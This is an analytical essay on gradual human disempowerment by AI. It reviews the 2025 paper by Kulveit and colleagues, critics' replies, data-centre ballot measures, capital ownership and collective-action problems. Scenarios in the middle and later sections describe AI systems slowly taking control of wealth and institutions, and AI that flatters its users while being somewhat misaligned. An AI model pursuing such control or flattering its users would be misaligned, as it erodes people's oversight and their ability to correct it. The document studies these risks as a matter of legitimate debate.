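A worker who earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 in tax keeps $35,000. If she and her colleagues strike, their employer loses output and the government loses revenue, so both have a reason to listen. If AI takes over her job and the government taxes the AI company to pay her $35,000 a year, she has as much money as before, but she depends on the state for all of it and has no work to withhold. The government loses no revenue if she is unhappy, and would save $35,000 a year by cutting her off.

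She used to be able to push back in several ways, such as striking, changing jobs and voting. Now she has to rely almost entirely on her vote, which is what shifting the burden means in practice. Her vote also faces stronger opposition, because the AI companies provide most of the government's revenue and can lobby for lower taxes or threaten to move abroad. She may hear about the dispute mainly through an AI assistant built by one of those companies.

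Her vote might still be enough to protect the payment for a long time, because nearly every adult would receive it and a party that promised to cut it would struggle to win an election. The danger is greater where rulers are willing to ignore an election and no longer need human soldiers and police. Redistribution looks like a good defence against poverty in a secure democracy, but it does little to prevent democracy from failing and leaves relative disempowerment in place.

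### The shell game

Kulveit has since complained that people who hear the argument keep counting on some other part of society to solve the problem. When he says automation could remove people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute. When he says the state may stop responding to people it doesn't need, they reply that democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent that. When he says culture may drift as well, they suggest that economic or political measures could fix it. He calls this a shell game, a phrase from an earlier criticism of technical plans for aligning AI. The criticism was that the difficult step in these plans always seems to happen in some component other than the one under discussion.

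He finds the habit especially common among people who work on only one of the systems. An economist might model wages in detail but assume the government is willing to tax and spend. A political scientist might study that government closely but assume voters can still find out what it does.

Kulveit presents this as a personal impression, and his co-authors have not endorsed it. Criticising how people argue also doesn't show that they are wrong, since each system might in fact protect people. The risk depends on whether the systems would fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy, culture and the state each have a 30 per cent chance of failing to protect people, and that people lose control only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing control is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. If a single cause makes them all fail at once, the chance is 30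 per cent, about eleven times higher.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity has been resilient through history because its many parts tend to fail for different reasons. AI could become a common cause of failure, particularly if companies, newspapers and ministries all buy it from the same few developers.

However, the incentives are stronger in some institutions than in others. A company that insists on slow human decisions may go bankrupt, while a court that does so builds up a backlog but has no competitor to take its cases. Judges and legislators can also decide that some rulings must come from a person. A country faces military and economic rivals, but it rarely disappears because its tax office is inefficient. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that the same pressures exist in all three systems, but it is much less certain that the pressures are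 strong enough to make all three fail together.

Others doubt that the systems correct one another well even now. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, whose author is new to the field, argues that the 2025 paper assumes society is healthier than it is. The essay relies partly on a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost, and that even fairly large majorities in favour of change usually failed to get it. The essay admits that people may dispute this interpretation.

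If Gilens and Page are right, voters were a weak check on concentrated economic interests long before AI could do anyone's job. That makes the state less likely to correct the economy. But it also raises a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, because American employers and the government needed workers throughout those years, and this did not give ordinary citizens much say over policy.

### The case for expecting a fight

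All of this treats people as having little influence over the outcome. Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this his main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a change, and he thinks a forecast without it treats people as passive.

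Jedlička calls the underlying mistake technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He offers military history as a counterexample. New weapons transformed war between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, but governments also transformed science. After the Manhattan Project succeeded in building the first nuclear weapons, governments directed large sums into research with military uses. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

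Interpretation is one of the processes he finds missing. People respond to what they believe about a technology, accurate or not. In a bank run, for example, customers who wrongly think their bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. If the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies, it may matter little politically whether AI caused them.

Beliefs can then lead to organised action. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a diagnosis and a programme, and those movements changed the society he had described. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička also cites the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the long religious wars that followed. He expects AI to create opposing groups too,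 "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or investments depend on it and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of those who lose work may be skilled professionals, who could organise better than the Luddites did.

Early decisions can also become very hard to undo, which social scientists call lock-in. Britain settled a dispute over incompatible railway gauges by law in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička thinks early choices about AI could last in the same way, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to run or keep them on their own servers.

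Countries also differ in how they could respond to AI. The European Union's long tradition of workers' rights and social security might help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict a technology directly. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere and produce a single worldwide loss of control.

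His last group of mechanisms comes from psychology. In a recent experiment, children who lived with robots at home formed strong bonds with them within days, although the robots could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Future systems could attract much deeper loyalty. But people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. An AI that watches over and instructs people from childhood might produce both devoted users and furious opponents in the same generation.

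The charge that the 2025 paper has no room for corrective feedback goes a little too far. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether one system might restrain another, and explain why they expect the restraint to weaken. They also describe a self-fulfilling expectation, like a bank run, in which students give up accounting because of AI. But Jedlička has identified a real gap, since Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would resist, how people would organise, or what would happen if resistance partly succeeded.

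### The social singularity

Jedlička combines these processes in what he calls the social singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI development, such as an intelligence explosion, after which everything changes. A social singularity is a sudden change in society caused by people expecting that threshold. They act as though it were already under way or inevitable, and their response becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. The social change could therefore come before the technology people fear, or even prevent it, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

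This is a useful correction to any account in which society reacts only after the fact. But by definition, protests and delays count as a social singularity only once they are powerful enough to change the course of AI, so the concept cannot be used to predict whether a particular protest will become that powerful. Jedlička accepts that the timing and character of such events are very hard to predict, and he leaves the question of when each mechanism becomes decisive to later research.

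### Stopped, or only less smooth?

Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could just as easily add to the drift. Lock-in might protect an early law that reserves certain decisions for people, or it might make a country's reliance on AI impossible to reverse. People who love their AI companions may vote against restricting them. Loyalists would also organise, and they would probably have more money.

Jedlička's own examples of resistance also had mixed results. The British government put down the Luddites with troops and executions, and mechanisation continued. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Writers Guild of America had more success in 2023, when it went on strike and won contract rules on the use of AI. But the strike hurt the studios because they needed writers. That fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people's influence depends on others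 needing their work, and it suggests that the same tactic would fail once studios could manage without writers.

Jedlička's criticism most weakens the unstated assumption that AI will replace people across nearly everything they do. Strikes, laws and hostile voters can all stop that replacement well before it is complete, and may stop it at different points in different countries. The criticism also weakens the claim that trouble in one system worsens trouble in the others, since an economic shock can provoke a political response that limits the damage. It barely affects the claim that people lose influence once institutions no longer need them. Jedlička argues that society may never fully automate, or may fight over automation on the way, but he does not argue that people would keep their leverage in a fully automated society.

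*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)) offers a helpful test here.

Disempowerment is permanent, by definition, only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A society in turmoil may not meet the second condition, because people who can still organise may recover what they lost. Resistance could therefore prevent permanent disempowerment without preventing every handover, but it has to come while enough skills, institutions and human officials remain for people to take the work back.

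An uprising that comes too late, or fails, could make things worse. Jedlička recognises that a government that suppresses unrest may strengthen the existing order, delaying change for decades or making a society's path permanent. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupts. Past societies often escaped such traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, which means judging the odds only from the cases that survived. None of those societies faced machines that might think better than their members.

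Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, explains how people might lose the capacity to resist. Public outrage focuses on whatever is most visible, which makes human deliberation look slow and inefficient. Institutions respond by delegating more to AI, people get less practice at making decisions, and eventually they can no longer contest the decisions AI makes. This is a conjecture about a future government, and a sceptic could dispute several of its steps. But it suggests that anger alone is a poor measure of people's ability to regain control.

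### Votes against data centres

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a large test of public resistance in the United States. Voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). There were 41 local measures, and the restrictions passed in all but one. Counts of the states involved range from 10 in The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* to 13 in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*.

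The movement had been growing for months before the election. Truthout, a campaigning outlet, reports that more than 500 local jurisdictions had already approved bans or pauses by then. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reported that a statewide moratorium had passed in New York by mid-June. By August, local officials faced recall campaigns, and The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) found opposition across the political spectrum.

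The issue also played a part in larger races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed data centres for years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, had called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent the face of data centres in the state, although a cryptocurrency group had spent $55 million against him. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called data centres and AI a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure does not show which way the issue moved them, and many other things affect a national election.

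These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is passive. Voters used the state to restrain some of the richest companies in the world, which is the kind of correction the objection predicts. Data centres are also a particularly effective place to apply pressure, because every use of AI needs computing power and a shortage could slow adoption even in offices and ministries that protesters have not targeted.

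But the voters' complaints listed in The Straits Times were about electricity bills, water supplies, pollution and deals struck without public consultation. Only the last concerns who makes decisions, and even that is about local officials and developers. People notice a higher electricity bill, but they may not notice, or may welcome, an AI system that settles benefit claims faster than the old office did. Developers can also build in places that have no ban, and the same article, an opinion piece, predicts that the expansion will survive "more slowly and expensively".

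The votes are limited evidence about the longer term because most of the voters still had their usual sources of influence: they have jobs, pay taxes and live under governments staffed by people. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this influence will fade later, and an election in 2026 cannot settle whether it will. It can show that people may act before then, and rules they pass now could outlast their ability to pass new ones. A vote to keep human officials in a service where AI was cheaper, faster and better liked would be a harder test.

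## If people still own the capital, who loses power?

Most of the Americans who voted to restrict data centres in 2026 still had wages to live on. If AI takes their jobs, many of them will still own shares, a house or part of a pension fund, and a fast-growing economy could make these worth far more. Someone who lives on dividends can spend, invest and lobby without working. Perhaps people could therefore remain in charge even if their work were no longer needed.

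Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, has developed this objection in some detail. He accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but thinks the 2025 paper doesn't fully trace where the money would go.

### Where the income goes

His argument about the economy runs roughly as follows.

1. AI does the work, so people earn no wages.
2. If nobody pays the AI systems either, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people.
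3. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push these down to subsistence, which for an AI is the cost of the computing power it runs on. Companies can build more chips and run more copies until each copy earns barely enough to keep going. An AI in that position cannot save, so it never builds up wealth of its own.
4. If AI wages stay above subsistence, governments can tax more than half of them and give the money to people.
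5. People as a group therefore keep most of the income that anyone is free to spend, although a small minority of them may receive nearly all of it.

Davidson thinks the same would happen in politics. A government that no longer needs its citizens may neglect them, but the president, the ministers and the heads of the AI companies would still hold their positions. These are perhaps a few dozen people, mostly in the United States and China. They would have strong reasons to avoid competing so fiercely that they all lost control, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. Davidson concludes that power would be concentrated, which he considers a serious danger, but that not everyone would be disempowered.

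He guesses that total disempowerment, in a world where developers have solved the technical problem of alignment, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this guess after a couple of days with the paper, without a model or data. It is also only a ratio, so someone who put the likelier catastrophes at 20 per cent would put total disempowerment at 2 per cent, which is still a lot for something permanent.

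The claim about subsistence wages is the weakest part of the argument. A defender of the paper replied that the same reasoning would show that monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, since human populations have often grown until people could barely feed themselves. Davidson answered that the human economy was never set up to serve monkeys, whereas people with money to spend would keep an AI economy serving them. But a few competitors can get rich even when average earnings are low, just as some companies grow enormous in competitive markets where most make modest profits. An AI-run business could also describe whatever it spends on itself as a business expense, which would make the tax in step 4 harder to collect.

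### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, developed a version of the argument in which the powerful stay powerful. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they start from states that live on oil revenue, and they expect both companies and governments to stop investing in ordinary people once AI earns their money. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, reviewed an early draft. The two accounts describe mostly the same mechanism but differ over who still has power at the end.

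In this account, the change begins inside companies, which stop hiring at entry level and then lay people off in waves that move up the hierarchy. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's power structures could eventually become permanent, with no way left for anyone to rise. Laine had described the same prospect in an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, where he was moved most by the thought of a static society with "a locked-in ruling caste". He also thought such a society would be more prone to slow AI catastrophes, because the people in power would have less reason to care about everyone else.

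Life in such a world might be comfortable. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, quotes Laine's best case, a society like Norway but richer, more unequal and unusually static, with AI rather than oil as its source of wealth. In this scenario everyone lives well, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives reasons to expect the gap between owners and everyone else to widen. The best investments increasingly stay out of public markets. When he wrote, an American worker could not buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI through a workplace pension, but the sultan of Oman could. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and know-how that make their underused workers more productive. Trammell concludes that, unless the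 rich become extraordinarily generous, only a global and steeply progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. His argument assumes full automation and a world stable enough that wars and revolutions no longer break up old fortunes.

The intelligence curse requires fewer assumptions than total disempowerment. It can happen without a coup, and without any AI owning anything or escaping its owner's control. Davidson finds the 2025 paper much more convincing as a description of how most people lose power while a few owners keep theirs.

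Someone without capital might find it hard to tell the two outcomes apart for a long time, but the outcomes call for different remedies. If the danger is that a few people own everything, spreading ownership would help. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and legally require them to invest it and live on the returns. Each person would then have an income that doesn't depend on politicians renewing it every year.

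Kulveit argues against proposals like this that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson replied that this is already true. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, while a person who lives entirely on capital has no other income if she loses it. Universal ownership therefore looks better than annual handouts, but it would still leave people more dependent on a well-behaved state than they are now. It also would not address the risk that owners as a group lose control of what they own.

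### What happened to the landowners

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, questions the assumption that humans would keep most of the capital over time. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that by default they would not. His example is the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land, dominated politics and should have been well placed to profit from the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries it had become a minor force, in many countries without violence.

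One reason was that the main form of wealth shifted from farmland to factories, railways and mines. An aristocrat could in principle have bought a share of everything new, as a modern investor does with an index fund, which holds small stakes in many companies. But index funds mostly hold companies that are already large. Much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new companies, and the best of them may need little outside money. A successful factory owner could start with a small loan and pay for the next factory out of the profits of the first.

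Landowners also couldn't tell how much rent to charge mill owners. A field's harvest was fairly predictable, so a landlord could set the rent to take nearly everything a tenant farmer had left after feeding himself. But the landlord didn't know how much a cotton mill on the same field would earn. The mill owner did know, so he could pay a rent that seemed high by farming standards and keep the rest of the profit. Millidge thinks AI agents operating on their own could build up wealth in the same way, even if people began with all the capital and acted together as a monopoly.

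Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners permanently lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they have about half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that incumbents in a changing economy capture less than half of the new value. At a loss of one half per round, they would have about 3 per cent left after five rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

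One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average covers only the families who kept their titles and money, and leaves out the French royals, the Qing dynasty and everyone who lost their land to revolution or reform. Both sides may be right, because a family can stay rich while its class loses control of the country.

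In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud used the same example and added the monarchy. He said that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. The monarchy fits less well, because its history looks more like a series of takeovers, followed by sensible surrenders, than like power slipping away unnoticed. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed after fighting their parliaments, and James II was driven out. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others.

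A bigger problem with both examples is that the mill owners who displaced the aristocrats and the members of parliament who displaced the kings were all people. Wealth moved from some humans to others, a shift that Drago and Laine's critics of inequality would recognise and that Davidson already accepts. Humanity as a whole loses out only if the newcomers are something other than people or companies that people control.

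Millidge's argument is mainly about AI agents that act independently, and he concedes that nobody has much direct economic reason to build them, because customers want AI that does what it is told. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies giving their systems a little more autonomy each year. One of his readers thought this too optimistic, since an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't, and the same should be true of AI. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to build systems that can run a business alone, though this would not by itself give those systems ownership of the profits.

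The comparison also raises the question of whether such a loss would be bad. When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful decline in human power might be good from an impartial point of view, since few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy. The reason so few regret it is that many other people gained. Whether the same reasoning applies to a decline in human power depends on whether the AI systems that gained would matter morally. Duvenaud's answer to Wiblin was that people should keep enough control to decide such questions for themselves.

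### Owning without deciding

Kulveit's reply to Davidson relies less on AI systems acquiring property than on owners losing control of what they still have legal title to. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds. The money is still collected in the king's name, but he no longer decides what is taxed or how the revenue is spent.

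Something similar happens in large companies. Millidge notes that shareholders rarely know much about the businesses they own, especially if they hold small stakes in hundreds of them, while managers know the business well and care about it every day. Owners can usually stop the worst abuses but do little else. If AI systems ran the companies, they would be faster and better informed than any human manager, and they would work in industries their owners had never seen. Control could therefore pass to the AI systems long before ownership did, even if ownership never passed to them at all.

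Kulveit also rejects the idea of a few dozen people controlling the great powers and companies. He thinks the person at the top is often closer to a servant of the institution. If a government's AI systems serve the institution, officials may end up approving whatever they are given. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials whose AI systems serve the institution wouldn't notice the problem and change the systems' instructions, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's stated purposes, including protecting its people.

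They disagree about culture for a related reason. Davidson expects people with money to remain the main audience and so to decide what sells. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what the audience wants, and that influence doesn't always follow money. He believes that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan affect what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Davidson responds that people would own the AI systems that produce the content. People own social media companies today, and those companies still serve users material the users later regret, but ownership does mean that someone can change the policy.

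None of this shows that owners would lose control. A shareholder who knows nothing about engineering can still sell her shares, and companies mostly do make money for their owners. The king lost his revenue because Parliament took it over, not because tax collection became too complicated for him. Kulveit's examples do show that a list of legal owners is poor evidence of who makes the decisions.

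### When a small share grows faster

How much this matters depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of all wealth, and that it grows by 5 per cent a year. The other 10 per cent consists of assets that no human effectively directs, and it grows by 15 per cent a year. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not a forecast. Total wealth starts at 100, and H(t) and M(t) stand for the two kinds of wealth after t years:

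H(t) = 90 × 1.05^t and M(t) = 10 × 1.15^t

The human-directed share is H(t) / (H(t) + M(t)). The last column of the table adds a 50% tax on each year's gains on the undirected assets, with the revenue invested under human direction.

| Years | Human-directed wealth, no tax | Human-directed share, no tax | Human-directed share, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 147 | 78% | 89% |
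| 20 | 239 | 59% | 87% |
| 30 | 389 | 37% | 86% |
| 40 | 634 | 19% | 84% |

Without the tax, people lose their majority after about 24 years. After 30 years they are more than four times as rich as they were at the start, so their disempowerment is purely relative and they may not feel that anything has gone wrong. Starting with less undirected wealth only delays the change. If it began at 1 per cent of the total, people would keep their majority for about 50 years.

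The tax has a large effect, which supports Davidson. With half the gains going back to people, their share never falls below 75 per cent. But the calculation assumes that governments can find the gains, and that they keep wanting to collect the tax when the untaxed assets are the fastest-growing part of the economy.

Most of the disagreement is about whether wealth that humans don't direct would exist at all. If there is none at the start and no wealth ever passes out of human direction, the human-directed share stays at 100 per cent whatever the growth rates. Owners could still become very unequal among themselves, which is the scenario *The Intelligence Curse* describes.

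The most obvious way to create undirected wealth is by law. A country could allow AI systems to own property, perhaps because voters had come to sympathise with them, or to attract business from countries that refused. A narrower law, such as one letting a company exist with no human shareholders, could have a similar effect. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", and propose restricting AI ownership of assets.

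Wealth that no human directs could also arise without any change in the law. Davidson argues that competition gives nobody a reason to let AI own capital, because owners could compete just as well by having their AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight. He means this as reassurance, but a fund that its owner never checks, and that always reinvests its profits, is close to wealth without a human director. The owner could still step in. Whether a human directs an asset therefore depends on whether its owner can take the money out or change its purpose, and on whether the owner would know when to do so.

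The second category would outgrow the first only if the undirected assets also earned more, year after year. They might do so if human involvement slows a business down, or if owners withdraw money to live on while the machines reinvest everything. But an owner whose AI advisers are as good as anyone's should be able to earn the same returns. She would keep her share if she reinvested everything, and would lose it only slowly if she lived on a small part of her income. This assumes she could trust those advisers to serve her, which is more a question of alignment than of capital.

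### The missing scenario

Another critic thought the 2025 paper never explained how shareholders and politicians would lose power along with everyone else. He agreed that it described a frightening route to power concentration. But for shareholders and politicians to lose power too, he argued, the world would probably have to lose one of three safeguards: AI honest enough not to lie outrageously or falsify measurements, no strong legal rights for AI until people have good reason to trust it, and no global war. In his view, while all three hold, shareholders receive most of the profits and can spend them on whatever they like. He added that if people were starving while the country built golden statues for its AI gods, a politician could win an election by pointing this out.

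The critic asked for one story in which each step seemed plausible and AI systems ended up settling the stars in pursuit of values no human shared. It could be a caricature rather than a forecast, but it could not end with dictators or rich shareholders in control. Without such a story, he found holes that he could not fill all at the same time.

Raymond Douglas, joint lead author of the paper, answered him, warning that his co-authors might not agree with everything he wrote. He accepted that outrageous lying could probably be prevented, but thought businesses could still do great harm through relentless optimisation and the selective use of facts. He expected the safeguard on AI rights to fail first, because competition would push people to hand decisions to AI even if governments never formally granted it rights. He admitted that he had little idea what the companies he owned shares in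 were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies either. Even a chief executive who notices a harmful practice can't stop it alone when every company in the industry is doing it to keep up.

This is a fair account of why bad outcomes can persist when everyone sees them, but it isn't the story the critic asked for. He replied that shareholders do very well out of companies they know nothing about, and he still couldn't see where their purchasing power would go.

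Another co-author suggested that a powerful person might knowingly agree to be rich and influential for a hundred years and then let an AI take over the estate and do as it pleases. Once some people accept such terms, others may have to follow or fall behind. This gives the elite a motive to hand over control, but, as Davidson pointed out, it doesn't explain why the AI could not go on serving the owner's heirs or favourite causes.

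Davidson came closest to giving a full scenario when he tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't quite serve people either. Using them gives people an advantage over others, while most of the resources go to things no human values. Those who benefit adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI deserves a share or that the distant future doesn't matter. They prefer AI that flatters them and treat warnings as attacks. Cautious people keep investing, but they start fewer companies and their share of the economy shrinks.

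Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought changes that large were unlikely. The story also relies on AI that is at least somewhat misaligned, so he then tried to tell it with alignment solved. In this version, developers could make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and the few who insist on the truth own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth. He thought this version was coherent too, but doubted that the market would favour falsehood so strongly that no warning got through.

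Duvenaud conceded much the same point. He told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small rent forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument. He worries about how exposed people would be. They might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy doubled repeatedly. But once land or energy ran short, a society that could use a family's acre to run millions of virtual minds might start to see the family's use of it as criminally wasteful. The family's legal title would still be valid, but nobody able to enforce it would need anything from them.

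## Would AI that does what people want prevent or solve the problem?

A family in danger of losing its acre might have its own AI, loyal to them and as capable as any other. It could warn them years ahead that the law was becoming less favourable to small landowners, find them allies, and draft an amendment to protect them. If everyone had help like that, humanity could hardly lose its influence without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues still doubt that having each AI follow its designers' intentions would be enough. Critics reply that a world which had really solved alignment would not have this problem. The disagreement is partly about what "solved" means, since it can mean at least three things.

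### Whom does the AI serve?

In the imagined city, an AI drafted a budget that closed a clinic in a poor district. The council had told it to protect revenue and it did, so it was aligned in the sense that it obeyed whoever develops or runs it.

In a more demanding sense, AI does what people want if it faithfully serves each user. An assistant serving a resident who relied on the clinic would tell her about the closure on the day the draft appeared, explain honestly how it would affect her, and help her fight it, but the council's system might serve the council just as faithfully.

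The most demanding meaning is that AI serves humanity's considered interests, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. Such a system would keep the clinic open unless there was a reason to close it that the residents would accept on reflection.

Kulveit uses the least demanding meaning of "aligned", which is AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks the convincing versions of his argument don't require misalignment in this sense, and don't simply end with a few people in charge. But he accepts that they rely on misalignment if "aligned" is reserved for AI that carries out the considered will of humanity.

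Davidson disagrees about the developer's AI, and would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI if it settled conflicts as well as a fairly competent person would. One reader pointed out that AI this well behaved would presumably not seek power either. Davidson's comparison therefore only makes sense as a claim about the overall odds. He must mean that developers might well fail to make AI this obedient, in which case takeover is the main danger, and that little danger of either kind would remain if they succeeded.

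AI that served humanity's considered interests, and had the power to act on them, would solve the problem almost by definition. It could let people lose control only if they would have chosen that after careful thought. But this doesn't explain how to build such an AI, and people's wishes conflict, even within one person. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes half-seriously proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI built to satisfy unwise people will not create wisdom out of nothing. If a policy brings a benefit now and a serious harm in 20 years, whether a user wants it will depend on which of these her AI tells her about. If she has asked not to be bothered with distant worries, an AI that keeps quiet is following her preferences, even if she ends up miserable.

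Byrnes suggests that a developer could build AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. He then objects that the wisdom would come from the developer, and that the AI would be deliberately changing its users, so they would no longer quite be in control. Kulveit has a related concern that an AI that starts from a person's conflicting values and works out where they lead could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad, although he says the results from existing systems sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

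The dispute is hardest to settle if AI faithfully serves each user. The case for optimism then depends on what people with good advisers would do.

### Why honest advisers might be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this case soon after the paper appeared. Duvenaud called it an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Greenblatt assumes that developers have found a cheap way to make each AI do what a particular person wants, then argues roughly as follows.

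1. People will ask their AI systems what would happen under various ways of running companies and governments.
2. If the answer is that an arrangement would leave every human powerless, they will choose a different one.
3. People explicitly control organisations. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and they can vote to change course.
4. If some organisations drift anyway, the advisers of everyone else will notice, and courts or other institutions can contain the damage. The drifting organisations may get away with some of the world's resources, but probably not most of them.

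Greenblatt expects ordinary selfishness to be enough for this. A board that handed its company to an AI with some abstract mission would make itself powerless, and he thinks most boards are too savvy to do that. It also requires little cooperation, because each person's AI can look after that person's share.

The last point relies on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever an unaligned AI might do to gain influence, such as investing aggressively, a loyal AI can do on its owner's behalf. People may still lose some influence because they also care about other things. Christiano imagines an unaligned AI that has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on shaping the long-term future. People have the other 99 per cent but spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI then has 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent, of the influence over the long term. This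 is nine times its share of resources, but Christiano regards it as a one-time disadvantage for people that need not grow.

He would presumably say the same of people who ignore good advice. Someone who defended the argument this way admitted that if only 1 per cent of people listened properly, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold. Those who listened would keep their share and might help others keep theirs. This would prevent the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, but the other 99 per cent could still lose their share.

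Greenblatt claims that humans as a group would still hold power unless the AI itself is misaligned, even if power became concentrated, some people used AI to seize it, and wars killed a great many. He finds these outcomes plausible, and does not claim that the transition would go well for most people. He also thinks that aligned representatives would mostly resolve the problem for ordinary people, provided they helped people effectively use the power they have now.

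The argument relies heavily on leaders asking for good advice and taking it. Leaders often appoint flatterers, and sometimes they ignore good advisers. Greenblatt would reply that leaders only need to be right about whether they are about to lose their position, and people with power usually pay close attention to that.

### Loyal to each, and still bad for all

Duvenaud accepts that solving alignment might be enough, but he doubts it because of collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for them and everybody ends up worse off. He thinks the disagreement depends on the empirical question of whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

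His example is a group of neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make binding threats, because a community gains an advantage by being the first to commit irrevocably to attacking unless its neighbour disarms. The less sophisticated diplomats might also refuse to sign a complicated power-sharing agreement because they suspect their side would eventually lose its power under it.

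A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Two rivals each choose between restraint and racing ahead. Both get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An honest adviser who expected them to meet only once would tell each of them to race, since racing pays more whatever the other does. If they meet again and again, and each stops cooperating for good once the other has raced, holding back is worthwhile if

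3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ),

where δ is how much each side values the next round compared with this one. The condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Davidson's hope that a few leaders who deal with one another repeatedly could avoid the worst competition is reasonable if each expects to be around for the next round. But if a single round of racing could eliminate a rival, δ may be close to zero, and excellent advice would not help.

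Greenblatt had a similar exchange with someone defending the paper, who imagined two teams, each with people and their AI. Every week both teams decide whether the people should stay in charge, and only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while Team B asks for as much as possible on the condition that its people certainly remain in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

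Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive. He also thought that, if alignment were solved, team B would lose almost nothing, because its AI could pursue power exactly as team A's did and still let B's people decide in the end what to do with it. B would therefore have almost a 50 per cent chance of winning, even if the winner took everything.

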